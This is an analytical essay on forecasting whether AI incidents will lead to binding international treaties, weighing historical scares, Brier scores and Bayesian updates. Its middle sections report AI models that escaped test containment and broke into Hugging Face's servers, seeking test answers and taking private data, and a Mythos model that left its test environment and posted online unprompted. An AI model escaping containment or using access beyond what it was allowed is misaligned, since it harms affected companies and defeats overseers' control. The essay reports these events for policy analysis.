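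Wilkinson and colleagues draw four conditions for a successful crisis response from three cases. They think the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 succeeded because the crisis hurt all the major economies, strong institutions already existed, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act fast. COVID-19 did not meet these conditions. After WannaCry, a 2017 attack in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day, Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies, but there was little new international governance. A rule that gave each condition a weight and predicted success above a cut-off would have five adjustable numbers and only three cases to fit.

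None of the three cases produced a binding limit between states within three years. The Basel III banking standards that followed the financial crisis were very influential, but they have no legal force in a country until it writes them into law. So it is surprising that Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that an AI crisis could lead to "rapid, binding and international governance change" if governments prepare. They also mention the Chernobyl conventions, but those did not limit reactors.

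Their practical advice is safer to rely on than their forecast. They want governments to draft modular treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks and set up private diplomatic channels. They cite a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, for which the United States had a full draft ready years before the politics became favourable. Preparing drafts and diplomatic contacts takes little effort compared with the harm a disaster would do, and they would be worth having even if two of the four conditions turned out to be wrong.

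### Dropping a case and estimating again

A simple check for overfitting is to remove one case and see whether the conclusion still holds. An argument based only on the 1963 test ban would have no evidence left. Without the financial crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues would have one reform within a single country and one international failure. Without Three Mile Island, the 2022 post's argument would rest mainly on an analogy with terrorism.

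We can run a stricter version of this check on the fourteen scares. We leave out one event, estimate the chance of a binding limit from the other thirteen, compare the estimate with what happened, and repeat this for every event. The average squared error, known as the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts.

One forecaster gives every scare the same chance of producing a limit. A competing forecaster keeps separate estimates for scares that came when negotiators were already discussing a limit and those that came when they weren't. Both start from Laplace's uniform prior and count only limits agreed within three years.

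| Events used | Same chance for every scare | Separate chances with and without talks |
|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Without Cuba | 0.085 | 0.093 |

Asking about earlier talks improves the forecasts across all fourteen events, but makes them slightly worse if Cuba is left out. So in this list, the evidence that a scare helps when a draft is ready depends on Cuba, the case that suggested the idea. The differences are small, and the idea may still be right, since a treaty has to be written before anyone can sign it. But forecasters should be less confident in it than the neat story of 1963 would suggest.

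Writing down predictions in advance is a better protection, because it puts the forecaster in Penny's position. A useful prediction defines what would count as an incident, sets a deadline, and specifies whether the expected outcome is a link, a duty to notify or a limit. It also gives the probability of that outcome with an incident and without one. The definition of the incident deserves the most care. In one of their questions, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that has sought power, for instance by taking control of financial accounts or hacking. That criterion is much harder to reinterpret afterwards than a definition of catastrophe that requires only that a foreign minister be worried.

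Even with good predictions, it takes a long time to learn which estimate is right. If the chance of limits after an incident is either 10% or 30%, each incident without limits favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 9 to 7. It would take ten such incidents in a row to favour it by more than ten to one. One incident that did lead to limits would favour the higher figure by three to one.

Using several analogies is quicker, and Kennedy's circle did so during the missile crisis. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the president had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe's governments blundered into war in 1914. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May later praised these men's use of history and advised officials to list how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing a lesson from it.

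Similarly, a forecaster who starts from a uniform prior and counts only limits would get an estimate of 25% from the nuclear crises in the earlier table, 17% from the accidents and 33% from the slow harms. An AI incident could resemble any of the three, and each group has so few cases that the forecaster has no good reason to prefer the nuclear figure. The spread between the three estimates is a fairer guide to the uncertainty than any one of them.

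## AI incidents that have not led to a treaty so far

Forecasters can now draw on AI incidents as well as those involving missiles and chemical plants. In the best known, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By 5 December, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed its part, no binding limit on AI had followed.

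It is too early to count the incident as another scare that failed to produce a treaty. Four and a half months after the Cuban missile crisis, there was no treaty either. In mid-March 1963 the superpowers were still arguing about inspections and had not yet signed even the Hotline Agreement.

### Too early to score

Suppose someone applied for one job six months ago and another last Tuesday, and has heard nothing about either. Six months of silence probably means a rejection, but a week of silence is little evidence of one, since even an employer who wants to hire rarely replies that quickly.

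Statisticians would call AI incidents that have not yet led to a treaty censored cases, because nobody has watched them for long enough to learn the outcome. Leaving them out wastes information, and counting them as failures makes treaties after incidents look rarer than they are. The lack of a treaty so far is stronger evidence that none will follow if most incidents that lead to treaties do so within the time that has already passed.

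The lack of a treaty four and a half months after an incident is hardly any evidence that none will follow. Seven of the fourteen scares in the earlier table led to a binding agreement of some kind within five years, but none had done so by that point. The quickest agreements, the two conventions after Chernobyl, took five months. The test ban took nine months and the Montreal Protocol took 28.

The July incident has one advantage over the older cases. People called it a warning shot before they knew how governments would respond, so nobody can have chosen it for its outcome. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether it would lead to regulation.

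### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards during a test of its hacking ability. The models searched other companies' computers for the answers to the test. Over several days, they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

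Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed that the models were its own. One of its teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May. In its August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, because capable AI agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

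The cause of the incident was unusually clear, one of the five conditions that seemed to help after other scares. The developer accepted responsibility within five days of the first report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour. Evidently, an AI incident doesn't have to end in the confusion over blame that Holly Elmore described.

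The other conditions look weaker. The known harm fell mainly on two U.S.-based companies, and OpenAI could repair its own systems without help from foreign governments. Three Mile Island was similar in both respects, and no treaty followed it.

The incident also gave Americans a reason to compete harder with China. Hugging Face's engineers had to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack, because the leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should therefore support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford University instead expected governments to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities.

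### What governments and companies did next

The first official responses came from inside the United States. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, according to the online essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. Altman had been in Washington the week before to press for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

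OpenAI twice paused some of its own work. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, after another research model gained limited internet access. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

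These pauses may well have slowed AI development more than anything governments did in the same months. But they applied to one company, which chose when to stop and restart. Even the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 involved three governments.

The main diplomatic result was a US proposal for a communication channel with China, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented it as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. The channel would carry warnings about any situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI", in Bessent's words, quoted in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

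The White House announced the channel on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both for the Chinese side.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither had done so by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, bound both governments and specified the equipment and the languages.

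Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration on 9 November 2026 (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

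Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement after the talks included that agreement.

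On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Guterres is leaving office after a decade (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so pursuing that deadline will fall to a successor.

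The table grades these responses on the scale used for the older scares, from 0 for nothing binding to 3 for a limit.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it requires | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Letters from a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general | Answers and records from one company | 0 |
| August to October | OpenAI's two pauses | Nothing, since the company acted voluntarily | 0 |
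| 25 September | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Talks, and a link once it opens | 1 at most |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Nothing binding | 0 |
| November | Trump-Xi talks in Shenzhen | Nothing in writing | 0 |
| 23 November | Guterres's call for a framework | Nothing | 0 |

The Paris Call's shared alerts would reach step 2 if they were compulsory. A written promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions could reach step 3, depending on the wording. Such a promise would also be a narrow limit, the kind for which the 1963 test ban is a better precedent.

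### Three treaties that might seem to count

A search for binding limits up to early December found a few candidates. On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Hugging Face first reported the break-in that same day, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. The treaty sets up a body for cooperation, and the governments must have negotiated it before they heard of the incident.

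The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is also a binding treaty, but it leaves each country to judge whether any use of AI needs a ban.

The European Union comes closer to a real limit. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban binds companies in all 27 member states. However, the EU regularly makes law for its members, and the ban deals with an unrelated harm. The amendment containing the ban took effect only six days after OpenAI's disclosure, so legislators had finished it before the disclosure.

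Someone who knew only the dates could easily think the July incident led to two of these three. They could make the same mistake by thinking the 1973 nuclear alert led to the 1974 treaty on underground tests.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to write binding rules, although more than 100 countries wanted them. Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a treaty, and that after thirteen years of discussion countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The talks were not a response to the Hugging Face incident, but their outcome is a discouraging sign because a limit on AI would need American support.

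### Did the incident produce the US-China channel?

The channel came 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which makes it look like a response. The record before July suggests otherwise.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" on 12 May, and that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting and crisis communication two days later. Lawfare had published an article on an AI hotline before either proposal.

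Plans for the September meeting also predate OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters reported on 21 July, the day of the disclosure, that Bessent would lead talks with China in September. Several sources had already told Reuters about the plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

An earlier AI event may have mattered more. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was extremely good at finding security flaws in software. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited discoveries by Mythos and an OpenAI model when it argued in May for putting AI on the leaders' agenda. Mythos alarmed officials because of what it might do, so calling its release an incident is a stretch. If the release started the dialogue, governments responded to a demonstration of ability before anything had gone badly wrong.

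The July incident could still have influenced what the two sides discussed. In May, Bessent had said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. By September he was emphasising warnings about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, had expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, so the channel went further than he predicted. However, The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* had already listed "unexpected behavior in AI models" among the planned subjects in May, before the incident.

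The formula used for the test ban gives a rough upper bound on what the timing can show. Suppose that on 20 July a well-informed observer would have given some kind of US-China channel a 30% to 60% chance by the end of September. The likelihood ratio in favour of "incidents produce channels" would then be at most 3.3 if the chance was 30%, and at most 1.7 if it was 60%. This would be weak to moderate evidence about communication links and almost no evidence about binding limits.

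The Hotline Agreement is a fairly close parallel, because in each case a frightening event may have sped up an inexpensive measure that officials already had in mind.

The new channel may also prove less useful than the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the two countries used dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Chinese officials did not answer the Beijing-Washington hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. One existing military link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which would be too slow if an AI system were spreading through foreign networks.

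### What the wait so far is worth

Although it is too early to score the July incident, the wait contains some information. If limits were coming, they might have come already.

Suppose that in July there was a 30% chance the incident would lead to binding limits, and that incidents that lead to limits take 12 months on average to do so. Suppose also that, for those incidents, the chance of agreement in the next month stays the same however long the wait has been. Out of 100 such incidents, 30 would eventually lead to limits and 70 never would. After four and a half months, about 9 of the 30 would have done so. That leaves 91 incidents without limits, 21 of which would still lead to them, so the chance of binding limits has fallen from 30% to 23%.

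After 24 months, only 4 of the 30 would still be waiting, alongside the 70 that never succeed. The chance would then be about 5%. The general rule is

chance limits are still to come = (P × S) ÷ (P × S + 1 − P)

where P is the starting probability and S is the share of eventual treaties that would still be unsigned. With a constant monthly chance, S is e^(−t/m), where t is the time elapsed and m is the average wait.

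The average wait is a guess, which has little effect now but will have a large one later. The table keeps the starting probability at 30%.

| Average wait | After 4.5 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| 12 months | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 24 months | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| 36 months | 27% | 23% | 18% |

The nine-month row applies if AI follows the pace of the 1963 test ban. To match that pace exactly, governments would have to sign a binding limit by 28 April 2027, which would be quick. Two of the fourteen scares in the table, Cuba and the ozone hole, led to limits within three years. The ozone hole took three times as long as Cuba, and the average for the two is about 18 months.

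A constant monthly chance is also unrealistic, because governments need time to draft and negotiate. Suppose a treaty takes at least six months, and the average wait after that is another six. The overall average is still 12 months, but four and a half months without a treaty would be no evidence against one, and the estimate would still be 30%. After 24 months it would be 2%, lower than with a constant monthly chance. So the drop to 23% probably overstates how much anyone should have learned by December.

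These figures concern limits that the July incident might produce. The incident has a smaller effect on a forecast for the next one. If treaties take 12 months on average, about 31% of eventual treaties would have arrived by now, so the case counts as roughly a third of a failure. The forecaster who started at 10%, with the weight of ten cases, would move to 9.7%, compared with 9.1% after a definite failure.

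Officials' statements are better evidence than the time that has passed without a treaty. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). If such a statement is twice as probable from a government that will never accept limits as from one that eventually will, it lowers the estimate from 23% to 13%, a bigger change than the time without a treaty has made. Trump's later remark about joint guardrails should raise the estimate again, though probably by less, since he gave no details.

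### Incidents that drew little response

The July incident was not the first of its kind. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier ones:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude system to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records.
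- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.
- On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI.

The espionage campaign made front pages, but in Washington it led to little more than a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The Mexican case drew even less attention. None of these incidents has led to a binding agreement between states, although more than a year has passed since the espionage campaign.

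The size of the harm does not explain which incident got a response. The Mexican attacks exposed tax records and the files of domestic violence victims, while the models in the July incident took little private data. The responses may have differed partly because a human criminal directed the Mexican attacks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, stressed to Kahn and Forlini that the July incident had "no human in the loop" and that nobody had intended it.

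*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers another explanation, that incidents get attention when an organisation with authority presents them as important. OpenAI announced the July incident prominently, whereas the Mythos escape was one item in a 244-page technical document. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and OpenAI may have announced the incident prominently because it was serious. According to the essay, the July models' unusual hacking ability may also partly account for the official reaction.

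Even the July incident may not qualify as a warning shot in the strict sense. It alarmed specialists and some legislators, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the incident implied. Letters from officials are weak evidence that governments as a whole came to believe in a larger danger.

### From small incidents to a large one

People who hope for a treaty often say that the incidents so far have been too small. They assume that governments do not impose limits until harm or alarm passes some threshold. If they are right, the lack of limits after a series of small incidents is very little evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster that killed thousands.

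The next table compares three invented hypotheses. The last column gives the probability that five small incidents in a row would lead to no limits.

| Hypothesis | Limits after a small incident | Limits after a large one | Five small incidents, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments respond to scares of any size | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Governments respond only above a threshold | 1% | 40% | 95% |
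| Governments hardly ever respond | 1% | 5% | 95% |

The five small incidents that haven't led to limits count against the first hypothesis by almost three to one, but they don't help distinguish between the other two. A forecaster who started with equal odds on the three hypotheses would lower the probability of limits after a large incident only from 28% to 25%. The true reduction should be smaller, because this calculation assumes that none of the five incidents will still lead to limits.

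A weakness of the threshold theory is that its supporters can raise the threshold whenever an incident doesn't lead to a treaty. Before July, some AI security experts had said policymakers would act only after a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI". Anyone who now says the Hugging Face incident was too small should specify what would be large enough, such as a certain number of deaths or a week without power in a major city.

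Small incidents might also weaken governments' response to a large one, if officials get used to reports of escaped models and come to see them as an ordinary drawback of the technology. Many people already suspect AI companies of exaggerating dangers to advertise their products. Small incidents can also lead companies to fix the most visible faults, which makes a treaty seem less necessary.

The effect of successive incidents could also build up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the July incident might not prompt regulation in isolation, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers. This view has some support, because officials reacted more strongly in July and August than they had to the earlier espionage campaign. If they were already growing numb to incidents, one would expect a weaker reaction. But the later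 incident was also stranger, which may partly explain the difference.

The test ban is one example of a slow build-up. The contamination of the Lucky Dragon's crew in 1954 would count as a failure under the rules used for the fourteen scares, because the three nuclear powers signed no treaty for nine years. But it helped start the public alarm about fallout that made a ban on atmospheric tests popular by 1963.
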